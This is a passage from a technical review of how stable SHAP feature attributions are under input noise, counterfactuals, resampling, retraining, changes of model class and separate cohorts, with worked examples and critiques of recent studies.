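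The steeper the model, the more its SHAP values can change when noise moves the input. Suppose the prediction changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance the input moves. A SHAP value is a weighted average of differences $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. Each of the two terms can change by at most $L$ times the distance, so the SHAP value can change by at most $2L$ times the distance. If $L = 3$ and the input moves by 0.1, the SHAP value can change by at most 0.6. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves related guarantees for SHAP and several other methods. These guarantees require only that the model be smooth with a certain probability, which is more realistic than smoothness everywhere.

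For this bound to hold, the model also has to be smooth for the hybrid patients that SHAP creates when it fills in absent features. If it isn't, a small change in the data can change the explanation without changing the prediction. For example, suppose a model gives a score of 80 to anyone with a temperature of at least 38.0 °C or a cough, and 0 to everyone else. If the four combinations of fever and cough are equally common, the average score is 60. A coughing patient at 38.0 °C scores 80, and temperature and cough each have a SHAP value of +10. At 37.9 °C, the same patient still scores 80, but the SHAP values are −10 for temperature and +30 for cough.

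Both explanations are exact. The cough alone now accounts for the high score, and a normal temperature counts slightly against it. Whether a doctor should worry about the change depends on what the explanation is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that someone debugging a model may want to see every such quirk, while someone trying to learn about the disease needs an explanation at least as stable as the model, and perhaps more stable.

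### Comparing a case with its nearest counterfactuals

Random noise can produce patients who could not exist, such as one whose diastolic pressure is above the systolic. Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, avoid this by comparing each case with plausible alternatives. Their procedure has five steps:

1. For each case, run DiCE, a program that looks for small changes to the features that would alter the model's prediction. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes it as balancing closeness to the original, variety and feasibility. The altered cases are called counterfactuals.
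2. Repeat this with several random seeds and pool the results.
3. Remove duplicates and keep the $K$ counterfactuals nearest to the original case.
4. Compute SHAP values for the case and its counterfactuals, with the same background data and on the log-odds scale.
5. Record how far each feature's SHAP value shifts, and summarize the shifts in one instability score per case.

Pooling over seeds makes sense because DiCE's search is partly random. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* compared the feature rankings of several methods over 50 runs per case. DiCE's rankings were far less repeatable than SHAP's, and on one dataset their repeatability was close to that of a random baseline. Sharing the background removes another source of noise, since Hwang and colleagues found that resampling the background rows can by itself reorder features. The log-odds scale keeps shifts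 comparable between borderline and confident predictions. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 95% only to 98%.

Käsbohrer and colleagues applied the procedure to four tabular datasets used in fairness research. The models were a logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network), and decision trees, including boosted and bagged versions. For each model, they compared the stability of explanations between groups of people and identified the features that most often drove the shifts. They were concerned that small, realistic changes to a case can cause large shifts in its explanation.

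Logistic regression shows how much of such a shift is unavoidable. It is linear on the log-odds scale, so a feature's SHAP value shifts by $w_i(x'_i - x_i)$, and the background mean cancels out. Suppose each extra $1,000 of income lowers the log-odds of a loan refusal by 0.1. An applicant has log-odds of 1.0, a 73% chance of refusal, and the nearest counterfactual earns $12,000 more, which lowers the chance to 45%. The SHAP value of income falls by 1.2. If it was +0.9, it is now −0.3, so income has changed from a reason for refusal to a reason for approval. The explanation changes a lot, but it isn't fragile, because the model's log-odds fall by the same 1.2.

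For any model, the shifts must add up to at least the distance from the case to the decision boundary, because a counterfactual lies on the other side. A confident prediction will therefore tend to have a higher instability score than a borderline one. If a model makes more extreme predictions about women than about men, women's explanations may look less stable for this reason alone. Käsbohrer and colleagues report their scores with the distance to the boundary, the number of cases that had usable counterfactuals, and how many of the $K$ they obtained, all of which are needed for any comparison between groups.

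Shifts in the SHAP values of features that the counterfactual left unchanged would be more revealing. In a logistic regression, these shifts are exactly zero. In a network or a tree, they occur when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, as when the cough's SHAP value changed because the patient's temperature fell.

### Keeping only unchanged predictions

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, take the opposite approach and compare explanations only if the model's most likely class stays the same after the image is altered. Counterfactuals that cross the decision boundary, like those from DiCE, would all fail this test. The study used about 70,000 images, four image classifiers and five alterations. The table shows the share of altered images that passed.

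| Alteration | Average share kept | Range across models and datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 34.5% | 0–94.4% |
| Rotation by 15 degrees | 30.9% | 0–88.1% |
| JPEG compression | 1.0% | 0–11.7% |
| Brightness increased by half | 0.8% | 0–9.0% |
| Sideways shift by 20 pixels | 0.1% | 0–0.6% |

Without the filter, nearly all the comparisons for the last three alterations would have been between explanations of different predictions. But a classifier whose prediction changes 99.9% of the time when a picture is shifted sideways is not working properly, probably because of the set-up. The classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also ran them on CIFAR-10 and COCO without fine-tuning them on either dataset. They enlarged CIFAR-10's tiny images sevenfold and replaced the classifiers' final layer for COCO.

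The reported shares are also inconsistent. The reported average for ImageNet is 63.3%, but even the highest shares for the five alterations average only 41%, so the exact amount of discarded data is uncertain.

The filter also changes which cases the results describe. Predictions near a decision boundary flip most easily, so the surviving cases are mostly confident ones. In lending, the discarded cases would include applicants the model only just refused, who have good reason to ask why. The filter is also crude because it checks only whether the predicted class changes. A prediction that drops from 95% to 40% passes if the class is still the most likely of several, while in a yes-or-no model a move from 51% to 49% fails. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest adding a limit on the change in confidence, which would exclude the first case. Limiting only the change in confidence, whether or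 not the class changes, would also keep the second.

Even among the images that passed, explanations from GradientSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, changed a great deal. On ImageNet, their average Spearman correlation was 0.14 on the usual scale from −1 to 1 (reported as 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1). The average top-100 Jaccard overlap was 0.037, so the two explanations shared about seven of their top 100 pixel values. Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of an image, had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 on the usual scale. Its maps for some of these networks start from a 7-by-7 grid, so small changes average out before the pixels are ranked.

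Part of the measured instability comes from how the test compares images. If a picture of a dog is rotated, a good explanation should rotate with the dog, but a pixel-by-pixel comparison with the original will then show a large change. Even when the prediction stays the same, a change in the explanation isn't necessarily caused by the explainer. The patient whose temperature fell by a tenth of a degree would pass the filter, although a threshold in the model caused the SHAP values to change.

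### Noise in a cancer cohort

A study from August 2026 reports much higher stability for SHAP. It used LightGBM, a library for boosted trees, on 1,100 patients with various cancers from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data. The researchers added Gaussian noise at several intensities and left out some features. The aggregate Jaccard overlap between the selected features was 0.778, about the same as for two lists of eight features that share seven. The Spearman correlation between rankings was 0.858.

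It is unclear from the abstract whether the authors retrained the model on the altered data. If they did not, the figures measure input stability, but if they did, the figures also include the effects of retraining, which may have changed how much the model relies on each feature. Leaving out features would not have required retraining, because a trained LightGBM model accepts missing values.

The answer also affects the study's main biological claim. One gene, SPRR1B, kept appearing among the important features, and the paper presents this as confirmation that the model captures robust biological signals. If the model was fixed, this would be weak confirmation, because a model that relies heavily on a gene will usually still rely on it after noise is added to the patients' data, even if the original association was an artifact of how laboratories processed the samples. An aggregate over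 all noise levels also doesn't show how quickly stability falls as the noise grows.

### Why studies disagree about SHAP

In 2024, Vascotto and colleagues left SHAP out of their tests because of its "known instability", but Ribeiro, Cardoso and colleagues, in *How Reliable and Stable are Explanations of XAI Methods?* (2024), ranked it the most stable of six methods.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained four models on a diabetes dataset of 768 people, then exchanged 4%, 6% or 10% of the test cases. SHAP's global ranking stayed exactly the same for every model, and in separate tests it changed only above 30%. Meanwhile, the neural network's accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.57 at the lowest setting, and its ability to tell people with diabetes from those without fell almost to chance. (If only 4% of the cases had changed, accuracy could have fallen by at most 0.04, so the alteration must have reached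 further than the percentages suggest.)

SHAP can easily pass a stability test based on global rankings when the alteration moves values from one person to another. In a linear model, swapping values between people changes neither a feature's coefficient nor its average distance from the mean, so its global importance stays the same. SHAP doesn't use the true outcomes, whereas three of the competing methods, Dalex, Eli5 and Lofo, rank features by their effect on the model's performance, so their rankings change when performance collapses.

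*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* cites an experiment by Pawlicki in which shuffling values disturbed local SHAP explanations more than adding Gaussian noise or inserting medians did. How much they were disturbed also differed between datasets. Shuffling can change values a lot. For example, giving a patient the blood pressure of another patient chosen at random typically changes the value by 1.4 standard deviations, fourteen times as much as Gaussian noise of 0.1 standard deviations does.

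Which method is most stable can depend on the measure, even when the data and models stay the same. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared SHAP, LIME and a third method, LPI, on logistic regression and naive Bayes models. SHAP was the most stable by the local Lipschitz measure, but LPI was by measures based on the five most important features. These measures can disagree because a tiny change in SHAP values can swap the order of two nearly equal features, while a large change can leave the order intact.

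Measures also differ in whether they use the worst change or the typical one. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) take the average change in the explanation under small random alterations, $\Delta$, and convert it into a reliability score of $1/(1+\Delta)$. Suppose 100 noisy copies of a patient are each 0.05 away from the original, and 99 change the explanation by 0.10 while one changes it by 0.40. The average change is 0.103 and the score is 0.91, close to the maximum of 1. The local Lipschitz measure for the same patient is at least 8, because it counts only the worst copy. But if the clinic reports risk in percentage points and measures change by ordinary distance, the reliability score drops to 0.09.

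Sengupta and colleagues found that SHAP was often unstable, while measures of statistical dependence such as mutual information were more stable. But mutual information describes a whole dataset, not individual predictions, so it should change little when one patient's data change.

The evidence behind Vascotto and colleagues' decision to exclude SHAP is also mixed. It includes Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's tests, but also work on models deliberately built to hide their bias from SHAP, which is a different problem from noisy data. Vascotto and colleagues tested three other methods on altered cases generated to resemble the real data, reasoning that a model's behaviour on unrealistic cases is a poor guide to its explanations in use. This would help SHAP less than most methods, because SHAP's hybrid patients can be unrealistic even when both the original and the altered patient are realistic.

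Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Position*, argue that stability depends on both the model and the explanation method, so researchers should test several methods before they call a model's explanations stable. SHAP's behaviour fits this, since it was stable on a linear classifier but unstable on a neural network. The size of the noise should also suit the application. For example, a hospital that knows how much two readings from the same patient usually differ can add noise of that size and check whether the explanation changes more than the change in the prediction warrants.

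## Retraining the model on resampled data

If a hospital had happened to treat different patients last year, a risk model trained on their data would have been slightly different, and the hospital might have reported different risk factors. Resampling stability is how similar the explanations would have been between the two models. Researchers can't draw a new sample of last year's patients, so they imitate one by reusing the data they have.

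### The bootstrap and cross-validation

The bootstrap draws cases at random from the dataset, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some cases appear several times and others not at all. The chance that a given case never comes up in n draws is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%, so each sample contains about 63% of the distinct cases. The analyst trains a model on each sample, ranks the features by global importance, and counts how often each feature ranks in, say, the top ten.

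Cross-validation divides the cases into k equal parts and trains k models, each with a different part left out. The analyst explains each model's predictions for the part left out of its training, and can get more rankings by repeating the procedure with new random divisions.

Rankings from cross-validation tend to look more stable than they should, because the training sets overlap so much. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight of their nine folds. If a model simply predicts the average outcome for everyone, its predictions from two of these training sets typically differ by only 35% as much as predictions from two fresh samples the size of the full dataset. With five folds, the figure is 56%. Predictions from two bootstrap samples differ by about as much as those from fresh samples. For more flexible models, the bootstrap is only approximately right, since repeated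 cases can act as extra evidence when a tree is fitted.

Training many models measures stability only if the analyst compares them. Lombardi, Diacono and colleagues (2022), in *A robust framework to investigate the reliability and stability*, used random forests to tell healthy people from those with mild cognitive impairment or dementia, based on ten cognitive and functional scores from 6,285 visits. For each person, they trained 100 forests on random subsets of the other people's visits. They then reduced the results to one set of SHAP values per visit and compared those sets between people and between first and last visits. They did not report how much an explanation varies from one forest to the next, although the 100 forests would have been enough to show it. Their finding that explanations varied most among people classified as having dementia is therefore about differences between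 patients. *Explainable Deep Learning for Personalized Age Prediction With Brain Morphology*, a study of brain age, compared explanations across training sets and found SHAP values more consistent than LIME's.

### Importance as a distribution

*RoSHAP*, from May 2026, introduces a method of the same name that treats a feature's global importance as a distribution instead of a single number. It works as follows:

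1. Draw a bootstrap sample and train a model on it.
2. Compute SHAP values for the cases that the sample left out.
3. For each feature, add up the absolute SHAP values over those cases. The sum is the feature's importance in this run.
4. Repeat many times and estimate the distribution of each feature's importance.

The method then ranks the features by a score:

$$\mathrm{RoSHAP}_j = (1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

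$P_{0j}$ is the share of runs in which feature $j$ has exactly zero importance, $m_j$ is its median importance in the other runs, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation over all runs. The score is the product of how often the feature matters, $1-P_{0j}$, how much it matters, $m_j$, and how steady it is, $m_j/s_j$. A feature with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 that is never zero scores 100/2 = 50. A feature with a median of 12, a standard deviation of 6 and zero importance in a tenth of runs ranks lower despite its higher median, because it scores 0.9 × 144/6 = 21.6.

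A reader who sees only the 21.6 can't tell whether the feature is weak or unsteady. The steadiness term is a signal-to-noise ratio. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025) studied how explanations of language models vary with training randomness and found that such ratios poorly reflect how relevant one word is compared with another.

The developers tested the score using XGBoost on simulated data with 600 cases and 1,000 features, only ten of which carried information about the outcome.

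| Ranking method | Informative features in the top 12 | Rank of the lowest informative feature |
|---|---|---|
| RoSHAP, 1,000 runs | 8 | 85 |
| RoSHAP, 10 runs | 8 | 317 |
| Ordinary SHAP, one train–test split | 5 | 670 |

(The paper's text gives four for ordinary SHAP, but its table lists five.)

The result for ordinary SHAP, which came from a single split, is suspiciously bad. The feature with the strongest signal had zero importance and ranked 669th. In the bootstrap, the same feature had some importance in all 1,000 runs, even though each model was trained on only 63% of the distinct cases. Either the single split was extremely unlucky or it differed in some other way. Averaging the results of many single splits would have made a fairer comparison.

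The developers argue that ten runs, which take a hundredth of the computation of 1,000, can be enough. If a feature's importance is roughly normally distributed, a median and a standard deviation describe it. But the score is calculated by dividing by the standard deviation, and estimating that from ten runs typically gives an error of about 24%, compared with 2% for 1,000 runs. Even with 1,000 runs, the second- and third-ranked features scored 347 and 339, too close to rank one above the other.

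The proof of normality also assumes that the SHAP values of different cases are independent. But within one run they all come from the same model, so if that model happens to rely heavily on a feature, the feature's absolute SHAP values rise for many cases at once. The feature's importance may still be close to normally distributed, as it mostly was in the simulation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

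One of the real datasets has 72 leukaemia patients and 7,129 gene-expression measurements. Models from three different train–test splits all classified their test patients perfectly, yet the top three genes differed between models. Over 500 bootstrap runs, only about eight genes contributed much. The developers also retrained a vision model 50 times and explained its classification of a photo of a ship. The most important patch was on the water in one run and on the ship in another.

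The developers evaluated the rankings on tabular data by training new models on only the top features. Models trained on RoSHAP's top features did well on the leukaemia data and about as well as those trained on other methods' top features on two larger datasets. This is weak evidence that the ranking is stable, because the three leukaemia models had already shown that different genes can predict equally well.

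RoSHAP also lets the analyst screen out features before resampling. With thousands of genes, this screening may be the least stable step, but the bootstrap measures its instability only if the analyst repeats the screening in every run.

### A pneumonia model with very stable features

Clinical studies usually do something simpler. Coppola, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia*, studied 206 children in three Italian hospitals, 42 of whom needed oxygen. Their best model was a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between the two groups of patients. They took 100 bootstrap samples from a training set of 165 children and ranked the features by SHAP each time. A feature counted as stable if it met three conditions:

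- It made the top ten in at least 90% of samples.
- Its importance had a standard deviation below 30% of the mean.
- It pushed the prediction in the same direction in at least 85% of samples.

C-reactive protein, lactate dehydrogenase, the neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio, the neutrophil percentage and respiratory distress each ranked among the top five features in at least 98 of the 100 samples. Coppola and colleagues conclude that the rankings are not artifacts of sampling variability.

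That conclusion depends on whether they retrained the model on each bootstrap sample. They describe computing SHAP values for each sample but don't mention retraining. If they didn't retrain, only the mix of children changed. A model that relies mainly on C-reactive protein will do so for almost any mix of the same 165 children, so 98% would be unremarkable.

If they did retrain the model, the result is more useful. Only about 34 of the 165 children would have needed oxygen, and a bootstrap sample would contain about 21 of those, so finding the same five features every time would be reassuring. It would suggest that another sample of similar children from these hospitals would have produced much the same list. It wouldn't show that the list would hold in a new population, or that the features are causes. Doctors gave oxygen partly because of respiratory distress, so that feature is close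 to being part of the outcome and would stay important however often anyone resampled the data.

The study also selected its predictors before training, in part with Lasso regression, which tends to keep one of several similar features and drop the rest. If the study did this only once, outside the bootstrap, the 98% covers only the features it kept.

### Near-duplicate features

Two of the five stable features overlap, because a higher share of neutrophils raises both the neutrophil percentage and the neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio. Overlapping features often make explanations unstable. The overlap is even clearer in Lombardi and colleagues' study, where one feature, the cognitive test ADAS13, includes every task in another feature, ADAS11, and adds two more.

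Suppose two such scores have a correlation of 0.99, and an analyst fits a linear regression to data from 165 patients. Both scores are standardized, the true coefficients are 0.5 each, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of each coefficient is then 0.55, larger than the true coefficient, but the standard error of their sum is only 0.08. One sample might give coefficients of 1.0 and 0.0, and the next 0.1 and 0.9. The predictions barely change, because the two scores nearly always rise and fall together.

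For a patient one standard deviation above the mean on both scores, the SHAP values equal the coefficients, and they can vary widely from sample to sample while their sum stays close to 1. An analyst can therefore get a more stable explanation by reporting the two scores as a group, as long as they add the SHAP values before taking absolute values. For example, SHAP values of 1.3 and −0.3 add up to 1.0, but their absolute values add up to 1.6.

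How much importance moves between near-duplicates depends on the model:

- Boosted trees pick the best feature at each split, so a few patients can decide which one wins. Once a tree has split on the winner, the other has little to add.
- Random forests usually consider only a random subset of features at each split, so both get a turn.
- A penalty on squared coefficients favours an even division, because 0.5² + 0.5² is half of 1² + 0². This is stable, but the even division comes from the penalty and not from the patients.

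Counting how often a feature makes the top ten can hide the importance of near-duplicate features when some models rely on one and some on the other. Suppose ADAS11 has an importance of 8 in half of the bootstrap runs and 0 in the other half, and ADAS13 has the reverse. Neither comes close to Coppola and colleagues' 90% threshold, and each gets a RoSHAP score of 0.5 × 8²/4 = 8. A third feature with a mean importance of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 32, even though every model relied about twice as much on one of the two ADAS scores as on this feature.

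*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Neuroimaging of Alzheimer's Disease*, a review, warns that SHAP can misallocate importance because it assumes that features are independent. Conditional SHAP drops this assumption and divides importance more steadily. If a model uses only one of two identical features, each gets half the credit, because knowing either one reveals the prediction. However, this gives credit to a feature the model never uses, as happened with body mass index in the mortality model.

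### Retraining after the data change

In 2023, Meyer and colleagues tested a situation closer to what a lender faces. They changed the training data slightly, rather than drawing a new sample, and retrained a neural network from the same initial weights. They added a small amount of Gaussian noise to two datasets and data from later years to the third. The table compares the top five features from Kernel SHAP before and after retraining.

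| Dataset | Number of features | Change | Average sign agreement | Cases with the same five features and signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy by country | 18 | Later years added | 0.61 | 5% |
| Loan applications (HELOC) | 23 | Noise | 0.70 | 9% |
| Adult income | 6 | Noise | 0.84 | 32% |

On the life-expectancy data, test accuracy stayed at about 94% even though the explanations changed. The 0.84 for Adult income is less impressive than it looks, because two random lists of five features out of six share 83% of their features on average, although their signs would not always match. The other two results involve 18 and 23 features, so they also include some run-to-run noise from Kernel SHAP.

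Meyer and colleagues also found that explanations can be made more stable with weight decay, a penalty on large weights in a neural network. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a stronger penalty lowers the limit on how far the weights can move after a given change in the data. In the life-expectancy experiment, sign agreement for SHAP rose from 0.52 without weight decay to 0.67 with the strongest setting, with little loss of accuracy. They recommend using as much weight decay as possible while keeping accuracy acceptable. The accuracy limit is needed because a strong enough penalty makes the model's output constant, and its SHAP values are then perfectly stable but all zero.

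### Averages that match no model

Many analysts deal with unstable explanations by averaging them. Suppose three features have importances of 8, 2 and 1 in half of the retrained models, and 2, 8 and 1 in the other half. The average is 5, 5 and 1, which describes none of the models. Bogaert and colleagues prefer to measure stability by the correlation of each explanation with the mean explanation. In this example, the two kinds of explanation have a correlation of −0.26 with each other, but each has a correlation of 0.61 with the mean, which looks like moderate agreement.

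*EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2026) looks for such groups by training a model 1,000 times on the same training set, computing the global importance of each feature each time, and clustering the results. For logistic regression on 569 breast tumours, Bensmail found two clusters in each of ten train–test splits, with an average accuracy of about 96% to 98%. The runs differed only in C, a setting that controls the penalty on large coefficients and ranged from 0.01 to 100. When Bensmail fixed C, the clusters merged into one because fitting involves no randomness, so all 1,000 models were the same.

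The evidence for logistic regression doesn't support Bensmail's claim that the clusters are distinct ways of explaining the data and coexist even when C is nearly the same. The method, as described, subtracts the average explanation from each one and rescales the result to length 1, which can split a continuous range of explanations into two clusters. For example, if models divide importance between two features in every ratio from 40:60 to 60:40, these steps move every model below 50:50 to one point and every model above it to another.

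The reported values of C are also puzzling. On a fixed training set, this kind of logistic regression has exactly one solution for each C, and the solution changes smoothly as C changes, so models with similar C should mostly fall in the same cluster. But in Bensmail's tables, both clusters cover nearly the whole range of C and have similar average values, as if C had been assigned at random. A mismatch between the runs and their recorded settings would explain this, and it is hard to see what else would.

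The random forests are better evidence because their training is random. They had similar accuracy, but their explanations formed two partly overlapping groups. However, the forests also differed in settings such as depth and the number of features considered at each split, so the groups may reflect those differences.

Bensmail's warning about averages holds even if the clusters are really a smooth curve, because the average of points on a curve is usually not on the curve. The choice between accurate models can also matter a great deal to one patient. In one split, two logistic regressions had similar accuracy, but one gave a malignant tumour a 72% probability of being malignant and the other gave it 4%. The two models' probabilities differed by more than 30 percentage points for 15 of about 171 test tumours, so their SHAP values had to differ too.

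### Same decision, different kind of model

A lender can also change the type of model when it retrains. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets and compared their SHAP values for cases that all five models put in the same class. The average Spearman correlation was 0.676 between two tree models but only 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression. On COMPAS, the dataset about criminal defendants, the feature that contributed most to a high-risk prediction was prior convictions for XGBoost and age for logistic regression.

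Some of this gap may come from the explainers, because Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for logistic regression, and the two can fill in absent features differently. On five of the datasets, using LIME for every model shrank the gap from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana suggests this is because LIME approximates every model with a linear one. Neural networks fit the pattern poorly. In a further experiment, pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of 0.552, hardly more than the 0.509 between a neural network and a model of either other type.

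Thackshanaramana puts most weight on a different comparison. Two XGBoost models trained on the same data, differing only in their random seed, had a correlation of exactly 1.000, against 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the two XGBoost models were probably identical, and the gap of 0.26 is a better guide.

The paper also argues that the gap is permanent, because tree models that make the same predictions will converge on the same explanation as the data grow. The argument has four steps:

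1. With enough data, two tree models almost never put a new case in different classes.
2. Their expected outputs $v(S)$ therefore become equal for every group of features.
3. SHAP values are weighted sums of differences in $v(S)$, so they become equal too.
4. The Spearman correlation therefore approaches 1.

The second step doesn't follow when the models output probabilities, because two models can agree on the class and disagree on the probability:

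| Patient | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fever only | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Cough only | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, model A and model B assign the same class to each patient. If the four kinds of patient are equally common, the first patient's SHAP values are 0.34 for the fever and 0.19 for the cough in model A, and the reverse in model B.

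Requiring equal probabilities isn't enough either, because a dataset can contain near-duplicate columns, such as temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. One tree may split only on the Celsius column and another only on the Fahrenheit column. They will agree on every real patient, but TreeSHAP will give all the credit to Celsius in the first tree and to Fahrenheit in the second.

The last step fails when features tie. The SHAP values of irrelevant features may all shrink towards zero as the data grow, but their order can stay random. If there are many such features, the Spearman correlation can stay well below 1 even when the SHAP values are almost identical.

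Comparing models is still useful for a single decision. Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the correlations between the explanations of all pairs of models that agree on a case. When four models had an average above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the average was below 0.5. These cutoffs were set and tested on the same datasets, so a lender would need to check them on its own applicants, which it could do with the candidate models it trained before choosing one.

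## The same diagnosis learned in four different cohorts

Resampling can't show whether the same features would matter in another hospital or country, because every resample comes from the same population. To find out, researchers have to train models for the same task on separately collected datasets and compare the explanations.

*Cross-cohort generalization limitations in gut microbiome-based Alzheimer's disease classifiers* (Chakravarthy, 2026) uses four public datasets, three from China and one from Kazakhstan. The task is to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from cognitively normal people by the bacteria in their stool. Each of the 396 features is the logarithm of one bacterial genus's abundance relative to the geometric mean of all the genera in the sample, so its value can rise simply because other genera have become rarer.

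### Accuracy within and between cohorts

Chakravarthy trained logistic regression and LightGBM models and tested them in two ways. The within-cohort test is ten-fold cross-validation. In the leave-one-cohort-out test, the model learns from three cohorts and predicts the diagnoses in the fourth. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random person with the disease than to a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

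| Cohort | People with / without Alzheimer's | Logistic regression, within cohort | Logistic regression, cohort left out | LightGBM, within cohort | LightGBM, cohort left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang 2018, China | 43 / 43 | 0.665 | 0.506 | 0.673 | 0.596 |
| Ling 2020, China | 100 / 71 | 0.890 | 0.679 | 0.842 | 0.653 |
| Li 2019, China | 30 / 30 | 0.996 | 0.812 | 0.970 | 0.788 |
| Kazakhstan 2022 | 41 / 43 | 0.737 | 0.609 | 0.611 | 0.525 |

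Accuracy fell in all eight comparisons, by an average of 0.17 for logistic regression and 0.13 for LightGBM. The cohorts are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the drop excludes zero only for Ling 2020 and Li 2019. A shortage of training data can't explain the drop, because the models applied to Li 2019 from outside were trained on 341 people, compared with 54 for the models trained within it.

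The near-perfect result within Li 2019 may be partly technical. In the archived sequencing data, the average read length is 600 base pairs in every sample from a person with Alzheimer's and 602 in every control sample. Chakravarthy trimmed all the reads to one length, which removed this difference from the model's input. But the difference suggests that the laboratory may have processed the two groups separately, which could have affected the measured bacteria in other ways. Repeating the cross-validation 50 times gave almost the same AUC each time, but this would also happen if the model relied on a technical difference. Models trained on the other cohorts still reached an AUC of 0.812 on Li 2019, so its patients probably do share some pattern with patients in those cohorts.

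### How many of the top 20 genera agree

Chakravarthy computed SHAP values within each cohort, using the training folds as background and explaining the predictions for the people left out. He then ranked the genera by global importance to get a top-20 list for each cohort and type of model. The average Jaccard overlap over the six pairs of cohorts was 0.135 for logistic regression, or about five shared genera, and 0.058 for LightGBM, or about two. *Akkermansia* was the most important genus for logistic regression in three of the four cohorts. For LightGBM, each cohort had a different top genus.

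Whether sharing two genera out of 20 exceeds chance depends on which genera were eligible for the lists. The simpler baseline draws four random lists of 20 from all 396 genera. Two such lists share about one genus on average (20²/396), and their average Jaccard overlap in 100,000 simulations was 0.027. LightGBM's overlap is clearly higher (p = 0.005).

This baseline is too low because many of the 396 genera are rare or absent in China. In the Kazakh cohort, 356 genera occur in at least a fifth of the samples, but in the Chinese cohorts only 115 to 131 do. A genus that few people carry is unlikely to be important to a model, so the real lists come from a smaller pool than the random ones. If two cohorts had the same 120 common genera, two random lists of 20 drawn from them would share about 3.3 genera on average.

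Chakravarthy therefore also drew each random list only from the genera common in its cohort, and restricted the real rankings in the same way. The chance level rose to 0.052, while LightGBM's overlap was 0.063. Random lists overlapped at least that much in 24% of the simulations, so LightGBM's agreement between cohorts is indistinguishable from chance. Logistic regression still had an overlap of 0.135, which random lists almost never reached.

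Even the stricter baseline may be too easy to beat with logistic regression, because global importance depends partly on how much a feature varies. Some genera may vary a lot between people in every cohort, and they would tend to rank high everywhere even if they had nothing to do with Alzheimer's. Shuffling the diagnoses within each cohort, retraining the models and comparing the new lists would account for this. Chakravarthy shuffled diagnoses to test the accuracy in Li 2019, but not the overlap.

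Low overlap could occur even if the disease looks the same in every population. With 60 to 171 people and hundreds of genera, two samples from the same city might produce quite different lists, so the useful baseline is the overlap between models trained on separate halves of one cohort. LightGBM may also do no better than chance within the Kazakh cohort, where its AUC has a confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.73, so there is little reason to expect its most important features to turn up in other cohorts.

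### Genera that seem to change direction

For logistic regression, Chakravarthy also looked for genera that raise the predicted risk in one cohort and lower it in another. A genus counted if it was in the top 20 in at least two cohorts, with a positive coefficient in at least eight of the ten folds in one of them and a negative coefficient in at least eight folds in another. Eight genera met these conditions: *Agathobacter*, *Bifidobacterium*, *Coprococcus*, *Dorea*, *Lactobacillus*, the NK4A214 group, *Romboutsia* and the *Ruminococcus gnavus* group.

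Eight of ten folds can easily agree because their training sets overlap heavily. Suppose a genus is unrelated to the diagnosis, so its estimated coefficient is equally likely to be positive or negative. Leaving out a tenth of the people typically moves the estimate by about a third of its standard error. At least eight folds will then agree on the sign in roughly 80% of cohorts, and two cohorts will give stable but opposite signs about a third of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × ½).

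Based on the overlap figures, at most 28 genera appeared in two or more of the top-20 lists, and a third of 28 is about nine. Chance could therefore produce a list of about eight genera even if none truly changes direction. Chakravarthy presents the list as descriptive and reports no p-values for it.

*Romboutsia* has the clearest pattern, with a stable negative coefficient in all three Chinese cohorts and a positive one in nine of ten folds in Kazakhstan. Diet or genetics might explain the difference, but the Kazakh samples also went through a different type of sequencing machine, which read each DNA fragment from one end instead of both. With only one cohort from outside China, it's impossible to tell from these data whether the difference comes from the country or the machine.

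The same problem affects the whole comparison. Cohort accounted for 17.2% of the variation in bacterial composition, and diagnosis for 1.4%. Among the three Chinese cohorts, which used the same type of machine, the figures were 5.9% and 2.3%. Two standard programs for removing differences between laboratories changed the average leave-one-cohort-out AUC by at most 0.007. The programs may have failed to remove the technical differences, so this result doesn't show that the remaining ones are biological. Chakravarthy is an independent researcher and the paper's only author, so it would be useful for another group to repeat the analysis with the public data and code.

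Some outside evidence suggests that directions can differ between populations. Chakravarthy cites a meta-analysis of 17 studies in which people with Alzheimer's or mild cognitive impairment had more *Bacteroides* than controls in North America but less than controls in China.

### Why a mean SHAP value doesn't give a direction

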